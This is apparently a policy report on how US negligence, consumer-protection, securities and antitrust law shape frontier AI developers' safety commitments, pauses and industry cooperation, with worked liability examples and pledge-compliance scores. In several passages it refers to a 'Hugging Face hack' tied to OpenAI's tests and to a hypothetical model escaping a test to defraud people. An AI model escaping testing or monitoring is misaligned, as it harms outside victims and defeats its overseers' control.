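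Developers face less legal pressure over catastrophes than over individual deaths, even when the expected harm from a catastrophe is large. Suppose a developer expects 100 lawsuits a year over deaths, with an even chance of losing $6 million in each, for an expected bill of $300 million a year. Suppose it also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $100 million a year, but if the company has only $100 billion to pay with, its expected bill is at most $10 million a year. The expected harm from the catastrophe is a third of the lawsuit bill, but it gives the company only a thirtieth as much financial reason to act. If the catastrophe were ten times as likely, the expected harm would be over three times the lawsuit bill, while the company's expected payment would still be only a third of that bill.

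The remedies differ too. Parental controls are fairly cheap, and parents can see whether they exist. Securing model weights against foreign governments is expensive and hard for outsiders to check, and a developer that assumes weaker security will be enough may not learn for years that it was wrong.

Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, argued in September 2026 that developers should stop pretending they need a regulatory approval process that overrides product liability. The chatbot cases partly support him, since companies changed their products without waiting for a regulator's approval or a final judgment. But they made most of these changes after children had died, and product liability suits normally require an injured plaintiff. Even LASST, whose suit aims to prevent further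 break-ins, could sue only after the Hugging Face hack had happened.

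## How published safety commitments are used in court

The suits over young users were mainly about what chatbots did to people, but other plaintiffs, including several state attorneys general, have based cases on what developers said about safety. Keeping a published commitment can help a developer in court by showing that it took care, while breaking one can hurt it. A commitment can also hurt rivals that never made it, because a court may treat one company's precautions as a sign of what any careful company would do.

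### How one company's precautions become evidence against another

Negligence law applied to frontier AI developers before any statute was written for them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that US law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. Courts treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but a company that follows them can still be found negligent.

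The classic example is a 1932 case about tugboats that lost barges of coal in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the forecast. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the court found a breach of the duty of care even though sailing without a receiver was common practice.

A plaintiff could use the same reasoning against an AI developer. Anthropic runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons, which shows that such safeguards exist and that a company can afford them. If a rival released an equally capable model without classifiers and somebody misused it, the victims' lawyers would ask why the rival had not used them. The rival could answer that classifiers cost too much or block too many harmless requests. A promise that nobody has had to carry out, such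 as Anthropic's old promise to pause, would be much weaker evidence of what is practical.

Kierans and colleagues argue that developers also raise the standard for themselves when they acknowledge catastrophic risks and publicly commit to a safety standard, because this strengthens the case that the standard amounts to reasonable care. US courts usually let a jury hear that a defendant broke its own rules, but many don't treat this as proof of negligence, partly because that would penalise companies for setting themselves high standards.

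The paper goes too far in concluding that many developers "are already breaching at least one duty of care". Its example comes from NIST, the US standards agency, whose voluntary guidance suggests having a plan to halt work on a model that poses unacceptable risk. Many developers did not appear to have one. But a negligence claim requires an injury, and NIST tells companies to apply its guidance as suits their needs. The 2023 White House pledge, which the paper also relies on, mentions NIST's framework only as an example of a forum in which companies could develop shared standards.

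Warnings matter as well as promises, because a company is normally liable only for harm it could have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that developers who have publicly discussed misuse will find it harder to call it unforeseeable. The California Attorney General has made a similar argument in his suit over the Hugging Face hack, although it is not a negligence case. He notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and calls the hack "entirely foreseeable".

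Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes recommendations for the industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. A plaintiff could quote them as the company's own view of reasonable care. Anthropic could reply that the recommendations would do little good unless its rivals followed them too.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Even when a developer has clearly broken a promise, a victim must still prove that the breach caused the harm. If a developer promises to test a model every three months, runs a test late, and a criminal uses the model in the meantime, the victim would have to show that testing on time would have led the company to prevent the crime. Victims may not even know that they have a case. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, where the victim never learns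 that AI was involved.

The incentive to take care weakens further when harms are very large. Judges sometimes limit liability they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate". Damages beyond a company's assets also give it no extra reason to take care, as in Shavell's model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion.

van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that negligence law could make companies less willing to investigate their own models. A written finding that a model is dangerous would help a plaintiff prove that the company knew.

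This can happen even when the company would fix any problem it found. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that an unfixed flaw has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a $1 billion accident. The expected harm is $5 million. The developer thinks that if it never looks for the flaw and an accident happens, a court is 40 percent likely to find it negligent. Its expected liability from not looking is therefore $2 million. If it finds the flaw and leaves it alone, the chance of losing in court after an accident rises to 90 percent and its expected liability rises to $45 million, so it would spend $30 million on a fix instead. Since there is a 10 percent chance that it will need the fix, looking for the flaw costs it $3 million on average, even if the test is free. That is $1 million more than it expects to pay if it doesn't look.

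| | Expected cost to the developer | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Does not look for the flaw | $2 million | $5 million before any compensation |
| Looks, and fixes the flaw if it finds one | $3 million | None |

Society would gain from the test by spending $3 million to avoid $5 million of harm, but the developer saves $1 million by not testing. Testing becomes cheaper for the developer if courts grow strict enough that it thinks it has more than a 60 percent chance of losing because it didn't test. Rivals' published commitments to test could raise that chance above 60 percent by making a company that hadn't tested look careless. The fear of creating evidence should therefore be strongest for new kinds of risk that no company has promised to test for.

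Legislators can remove much of the problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, or having the law treat this work as evidence of care. They also suggest strict liability for some risks, under which a company pays regardless of what it knew. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already require the largest developers to assess risks.

### When a safety claim becomes a deceptive practice

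A regulator that sues a company for deception, as the FTC has in privacy cases, has to show that the company misled consumers, but not that a model injured anyone. Attorneys general can bring similar cases under state law, and they began bringing them against chatbot companies in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Target | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| By May | Kentucky sued | Character.AI | Harm to minors from human-like chatbots with weak safeguards |
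| June | Florida sued | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks |
| Summer | The FTC began an inquiry | OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible breaches of consumer protection law |
| August | Alabama began an investigation | OpenAI and Sam Altman | The Hugging Face hack |
| October | Eight states sued | OpenAI | Harm to children and misleading claims about safety |
| November | California sued | OpenAI | Assurances about the control of its tests |

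Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, which describes ChatGPT as "Built with safety in mind", according to News From The States. That phrase alone would be hard to punish because courts usually excuse vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery, on the grounds that reasonable people don't rely on them. Florida therefore has to connect the phrase to facts that OpenAI knew. The state's attorney general alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. If he can prove this, the warnings that staff wrote will be some of his best evidence.

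The eight states, which filed separate suits on 14 October, are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI tells the public ChatGPT is safe while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. All of these states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

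The states still have to prove these claims. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT, including break reminders and a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. Its spokesperson also said it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". A company that expects a court to impose safeguards on it has a good reason to want a law that imposes them on its competitors too. In August, Meta settled claims over children's safety for $18 billion and agreed to new safeguards on Facebook and Instagram. According to Levy, it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

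Some of the states suing OpenAI want much more than better warnings. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. No US legislature had imposed such a rule. It would be hard to get one from a state court under consumer law, but a settlement could include terms that a judge might not order.

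The Hugging Face hack is a less obvious case of deception, because the victim was another company and the model was not on sale. Fifteen states nevertheless told OpenAI in August that it might have broken consumer protection laws. They asked the company to stop the tests that led to the hack until it could show it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General. Alabama then demanded documents to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

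The California Attorney General is suing over specific assurances, including OpenAI's statements that it monitored its models robustly. A court can compare these statements with logs and internal policies. This gives companies a reason to make only vague statements that can't be checked this way, such as that they take security seriously.

A company cannot fully protect itself by saying less, though, because hiding a known danger can also be deceptive. The eight states accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose risks as well as making misleading claims. A developer's safest legal strategy is therefore to disclose a lot about the dangers while promising little about its safeguards.

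Executives may also have a personal reason to be careful. According to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, Florida's deception law can make company officers liable if they directed deceptive practices or knowingly allowed them. An executive facing such a claim could lose money even if the company could easily pay its share.

CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC had confirmed the subpoenas, which reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A subpoena shows only that the agency wants evidence, and the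 federal inquiry had produced no public findings by early December. But if the FTC treats safety frameworks as it once treated privacy policies, developers anywhere in the United States could face penalties for breaking them, and not only under the laws of California and New York.

### What Anthropic told investors

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it had to describe its safety commitments to investors. Under US securities law, a company can be liable for a material misstatement or omission in its prospectus even if the mistake was innocent, so companies protect themselves with long lists of risk factors.

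Anthropic's list of risk factors was unusually long. It ran to 69,800 words in the company's filing of 26 October, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Besides the unpredictable legal claims over its chatbots, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The list also included its dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). According to Axios, Anthropic also said that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and lead to changes in how it designs its models.

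In a 10 November amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic said that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. That same week, four advocacy groups quoted the statement in a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also quotes a Google DeepMind paper on the dangers of advanced AI, and remarks by Musk and Altman from 2014 and 2015. The groups agree with the companies about the danger and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent it.

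The suit may fail, but it shows how a warning that protects a company from shareholder lawsuits can help someone else sue it. Leaving the warning out would have been riskier for Anthropic, because investors could then have sued after a disaster. The State of AI, a news site, points out that talking about existential risk used to have few downsides for Anthropic and helped set it apart from its rivals, whereas a prospectus carries legal liability.

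In the prospectus, Anthropic was more guarded about what it would do to reduce these risks. Mowshowitz read the document as playing down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow its development alone, though it would let outside evaluators into the company. About a month later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed a training run by at least six weeks. The company may have changed its mind in between. It may also have been considering a delay already but avoided promising one to investors, because it could have been sued for breaking that promise but not for a delay it hadn't announced in advance.

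In one respect, Anthropic's commitments reduce its legal exposure. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A shareholder who has read this will find it harder to argue in court that a costly delay wronged investors. The same shareholder might have a stronger case against a conventional company that never mentioned such a trade-off.

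In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. This is unsurprising, since prospectuses exist to inform investors, and he suggests that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Anthropic's Risk Reports already provide some of the missing information, but outsiders have fewer legal remedies for an error in a report than investors have for an error in a prospectus.

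Anthropic ran into legal trouble with the Pentagon by keeping a commitment. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a California judgment that the designation was unlawful retaliation, though litigation continued in October. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by dropping the limits, but it went to court and listed the matter as a risk to investors.

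### Whether legal fears have weakened commitments

In theory, all three kinds of law create legal risks that give developers a reason to withhold commitments. Direct evidence that lawyers or executives have withheld commitments for this reason is harder to find. US law generally keeps a lawyer's advice to a client confidential, even in a lawsuit. A company that weakened a promise on legal advice would also have little reason to say so.

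The best indirect evidence is how Anthropic organises its documents. It keeps its detailed safety policy separate from the less detailed framework that legally binds it in California, and it told investors less about its willingness to slow down than its later conduct would suggest. Both choices look like the work of careful lawyers. They affected what the company could be sued over, but there is no sign they made its models less safe.

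Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported in May that some chatbot companies had begun to change their policies and practices to prepare for investigations. These companies were hedging if they added safeguards in case a regulator later demanded them, but withholding if they only made their promises more cautious. OpenAI's response to subpoenas from the California Attorney General is also ambiguous. He complains that the company provided little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, but many defendants would do the same, and the response concerns facts about past incidents rather than promises about future conduct.

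Developers made new safety commitments between June and November 2026 even as their legal exposure rose sharply, which is evidence against the idea that legal risk strongly deters such commitments. In those months, OpenAI announced a voluntary framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, Anthropic published a new Risk Report, and six companies signed a second White House pledge. The developers were also under heavy public pressure after the Hugging Face hack, which may have influenced them more than their lawyers' advice. Legal caution could still have affected the wording of the commitments, and the pledge had no enforcement mechanism.

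Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is still the most important case of a company weakening a commitment, and Karnofsky's account of it is mostly about competition and poor design. The lawsuits over safety claims also came after the withdrawal. If withholding becomes a serious problem, it will more likely appear in the safety frameworks that companies publish after the first large judgment or settlement in these cases.

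### Trading certified safety for protection from lawsuits

One way to remove the incentive to withhold is to reward companies for making commitments. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a safe harbour, which shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Developers could choose to have a private body certify that they meet a heightened standard of care. The government would authorise and oversee these bodies, which would compete with each other. Certified developers could not be sued in tort (the branch of law that includes negligence) when customers misused their models.

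Ball accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable if a model escaped from a test and started defrauding people, so his safe harbour would not have covered the Hugging Face hack. It would also leave consumer protection law in place, so the attorneys general could still pursue their claims about deception.

Ball mainly argues that AI is becoming a platform for everything else, like electricity or the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He also doubts that courts could set sensible limits on a developer's liability, because almost any misuse of general intelligence is foreseeable.

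He thinks lawsuits are a poor way to set safety standards. Most cases settle or are dismissed, so they create little precedent, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Roughly half of the money goes to lawyers and other costs, whereas a federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines delivers about 85 percent to victims. In the 1980s, unpredictable liability left vaccine makers, day-care centres and even some towns unable to afford insurance.

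The comparison with the telephone network is weaker than it looks because a developer trains the model that produces the answers and can teach it to refuse, while a phone company does not write what its customers say. Ball acknowledges that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the US economy. Frontier developers would get a similar protection with far less regulation, so certifiers would have to do most of what regulators do in those industries.

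van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even a conditional shield would reduce companies' incentive to do more than the conditions require. Safety practice could then stop improving while researchers are still learning what works. In the tugboat case, a certificate that did not mention radios would have protected the owner.

Whether the trade would make developers more careful depends on how strict the certifiers are. In the worked example based on Calfee and Craswell's model, a certificate would replace the uncertain legal limit with a known one, and the firm would take exactly as much risk as the certificate allowed.

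| Possible legal limits | Risk without certification | Strictest certificate the firm would accept | Risk if a certificate allows 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 4.38 | About 4.06 | 6 |
| 1 to 9 | 5.33 | About 3.9 | 6 |

This supports part of Ball's case, since companies might volunteer for a standard stricter than their current practice to escape the uncertainty. But they would prefer a lenient certificate, and his plan would let them choose among competing certifiers. If one certifier allowed a risk level of 6, the firm would choose it and take less care than under either kind of vague law. Ball foresees this "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. The government's minimum standard would matter more than anything certifiers required beyond it.

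Kierans and colleagues favour a cap on liability for certified developers, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear accidents in the United States. That law combines a cap with compulsory insurance, so victims can expect quick payment up to a limit. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a cap does not limit the damage an accident can cause. The insurance requirement would also be hard to copy if, as Anthropic told its investors, the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

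## Antitrust doubt and safety agreements between developers

A developer can face legal action for breaking a safety promise to the public, but antitrust law can also expose it to legal action for keeping a safety agreement with competitors. If it is unsure what antitrust law allows, it can protect itself by cooperating less. Doubt about antitrust law should therefore discourage safety agreements, whereas doubt about negligence law can lead companies to take extra care.

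### How a safety agreement could break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade, which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints. Suppose OpenAI and Google agreed to release their next models three months late. Customers would wait longer for a better product, and neither company would risk losing them to the other in the meantime. If the two agreed to leave out a risky feature, customers would get a less useful product from both. Sharing safety data is less of a worry, but a rival can learn from an unreleased model's test results what is coming and roughly when.

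A US court would normally apply one of two tests to a safety agreement between developers, as Felstead explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, which means the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the agreement harmed competition and the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Even if the companies show a benefit, the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved it.

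Safety does not automatically count as a benefit under this test. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for customers. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a better case for a shared safety test, since it could help customers compare models and encourage them to buy.

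The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general can all bring antitrust cases, and so can customers, who collect three times their losses if they win. Suppose 30 million people subscribe to chatbots, and a court finds that an agreed six-month slowdown made each subscription worth $1 a month less. The subscribers' losses would be $180 million, and the companies would owe $540 million. Any one of the companies might have to pay the whole sum, with no right under federal antitrust law to recover a share from the others. Calfee and Craswell's model suggests that damages this large could make companies avoid even agreements that a court would have allowed.

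### Which kinds of cooperation are riskiest

This ranking, from lowest risk to highest, is based mainly on Felstead's analysis.

| Cooperation | What a plaintiff could object to | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Very little, if the companies leave out prices and product plans | Rule of reason |
| Telling each other about safety incidents | Reports could reveal customers or future products | Rule of reason |
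| Testing each other's unreleased models | Testers learn what a rival is about to launch | Rule of reason |
| Setting a common safety standard | The standard could keep out competitors | Rule of reason |
| Hiring the same auditor and pausing if any company's model fails | One company's failed test reduces its rivals' output | Unclear |
| Agreeing to delay models, leave out features or slow research | Customers get less than competition would have given them | Possibly illegal *per se* |

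The legal risk of a pause depends heavily on how developers arrange it. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. Felstead goes through four versions of this scheme:

- **Voluntary pauses:** Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. The risk is low because there is no agreement.
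- **A contract between developers:** The companies promise each other to pause. A court could treat this as an illegal restriction on output.
- **A shared auditor:** Each company separately promises the same auditor that it will pause if anyone's model fails. The companies could argue for the rule of reason if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective.
- **A legal requirement:** Companies that pause because a law tells them to do not violate antitrust law.

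Companies can also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has long held that the Sherman Act does not cover genuine joint appeals to government. A developer that wants the whole industry to slow down therefore has a legal reason to seek a statute instead of a deal with its competitors.

A court might not apply the *per se* rule even to a signed agreement to pause. Judges sometimes decline to apply it when they have little experience with a type of agreement, or when a product cannot exist without some agreement between competitors, as when sports teams agree on the rules of a game. The first exception might apply to an AI pause because it would be new to the courts, but the second would not, since developers can make models without agreeing to pause.

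### Anthropic's request for guidance

By 2024 Anthropic had asked US regulators to say what safety coordination current antitrust law permits. In a submission that Felstead quotes, it said that such guidance would "mitigate legal uncertainty and advance shared goals". Instead, in December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under those guidelines, the agencies had presumed some joint research to be lawful if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. That presumption would probably not have helped frontier developers, because there are so few of them.

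Felstead argues that competition pushes developers to neglect safety, the same collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause. He thinks joint testing and incident sharing would probably survive a court challenge, but that legal uncertainty could still deter companies, since even a case they win is expensive and damages their reputation. He supports the claim about deterrence mainly with statements by Anthropic and the agencies rather than examples of projects that developers abandoned.

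Felstead suggests several remedies. A 1993 statute already guarantees that joint research contracts are judged under the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government can limit damages to actual losses. In the example above, notification would cut damages from $540 million to $180 million. But the statute excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it might not protect a pause. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers. He also favors a draft bill that would exempt exchanges of information about frontier risks, modelled on a 2015 exemption for cyber threats.

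Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department might respond to a specific plan. A letter could come faster than legislation from Congress, but it would not stop customers from suing.

### What developers did without an exemption

Developers began two notable safety collaborations in 2025, soon after the agencies had made the law less clear. In March, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members. The Forum also runs a fund for independent safety research. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. None of the Forum activities he describes limits what members build or when they release it. Avoiding such limits lowers antitrust risk, but competing companies also have other reasons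 to avoid them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models that year. They tested only publicly released models, which kept their product plans private. This reduced antitrust risk and also protected their trade secrets.

By September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, citing CNN, traces the talks to a July essay in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. A body that only tests models would carry fairly little antitrust risk. The risk would rise if its members agreed not to release any model that failed, although government supervision might help them defend such a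 rule. Elon Musk wanted competitors, including Chinese ones, to test each other's models before release, which would give them an early look at each other's products.

The calls to slow down raised the antitrust problem more directly. In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between developers, and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. These companies evidently did not think they needed a waiver to talk.

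On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The subscribers argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance.

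The companies can argue that praising a proposal is not agreeing to carry it out. Courts have also held that companies do not break Section 1 merely by following each other's lead. But the complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that their executives should say less in public about slowing down.

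Companies continued to make joint commitments after the lawsuit, with six signing a pledge at the White House eleven days later. The training delay Amodei announced in November, however, was Anthropic's own decision, and the subscribers had said they did not object to a company delaying on its own. Anthropic may have acted alone out of legal caution, or because no rival was willing to delay too.

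### Whether antitrust is an excuse

US officials did not welcome the request for an exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that on 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Congress was more receptive for a time. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but it had not become law when the subscribers sued.

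An agreed slowdown could also break European law, because the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements specifically mentions limits on "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Unlike that agreement, an AI slowdown would be meant to protect the public, but the companies would still be agreeing to limit their technical progress. The Commission is friendlier to joint research, which it says generally benefits consumers.

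Safety standards can also shut out competitors. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against including plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to what they did. Large AI developers could do something similar by making every new model pass a test that only they could afford.

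Anthropic has an answer to this objection. A post written on its behalf, which the newsletter The Code archived, says the company favours limits on the very best models but not on those catching up. It adds that SB 53 exempts smaller companies. This is a reasonable reply to Ferguson, since smaller rivals would gain from such limits. But it does not answer the subscribers' complaint, because customers of the leading developers would still have to wait for better models.

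Other critics think the companies don't need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and suggest ways to structure safety talks without an exemption. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins is less hostile to the companies but also says, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

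In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance or business review letters. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, argued that courts and agencies should not weigh safety against harm to competition. If experts with no stake in such agreements disagree about how to treat them, the companies' uncertainty is probably genuine.

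The evidence suggests that antitrust law is a real obstacle to an agreed slowdown but a poor excuse for avoiding most other cooperation. Developers shared information, tested each other's models and discussed a joint testing body without an antitrust exemption. But a court might find an agreement to slow down illegal, however good its purpose. Competition is also a large part of why developers are reluctant to slow down. In July 2026, senior staff at several developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

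An antitrust exemption would remove only the legal risk, and it is unclear how many developers would then agree to slow down. They could show they are serious by asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan with an end date and an independent tester. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, which could also protect agreements that do little for safety.

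## Pledges brokered by governments, from 2023 to 2026

A developer takes less antitrust risk when it makes a safety promise to a government than when it makes one to its rivals. Between July 2023 and November 2026, governments persuaded groups of frontier developers to sign at least four public pledges. The pledges are similar enough to compare, and the chance of binding law varied widely from one to the next.

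### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming, and let outsiders do the same;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
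- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail;
- research the risks that AI poses to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version covered only models more powerful than every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose models were less advanced could have released all of them without the pledge ever applying. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

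GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the companies promised to release model weights "only when intended", without explaining how they would decide. The companies disagreed on this question. Meta let anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were reluctant to do this. At least one company would probably have refused to sign a pledge that included any rule on the subject.

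Binding law seemed likely at the time. The companies presented the pledge as a stopgap, saying they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Biden issued his executive order three months later. After the boardroom crisis at OpenAI that November, an article in Lawfare described a "flurry of new policy proposals" in Washington and argued that the crisis had exposed the weakness of self-regulation. Concern about AI came mainly from ChatGPT's sudden success and researchers' warnings, since no AI system had yet caused an incident like the Hugging Face hack.

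### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the most thorough check on the pledge, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies, giving a point for an indicator only if the company itself had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it met it. The two agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies' average score was 53 percent.

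| Date of joining | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, all between 37% and 53% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The first signatories had a little longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge suited their businesses better. Inflection's score supports this, because it signed in July 2023 with the leaders but scored below the September group's average. The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, and averaged 74 percent. Inflection is an unusual case, though, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

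Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of them scored zero, and only Anthropic published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities (34 percent). The highest average, 92 percent, was for labelling AI-generated content, but companies whose models generated no audio or images got full marks automatically. The eight whose models did averaged 84 percent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

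The study measures only what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company that protected its weights well but had good security reasons to keep its methods secret could score zero. The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the child-protection point because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

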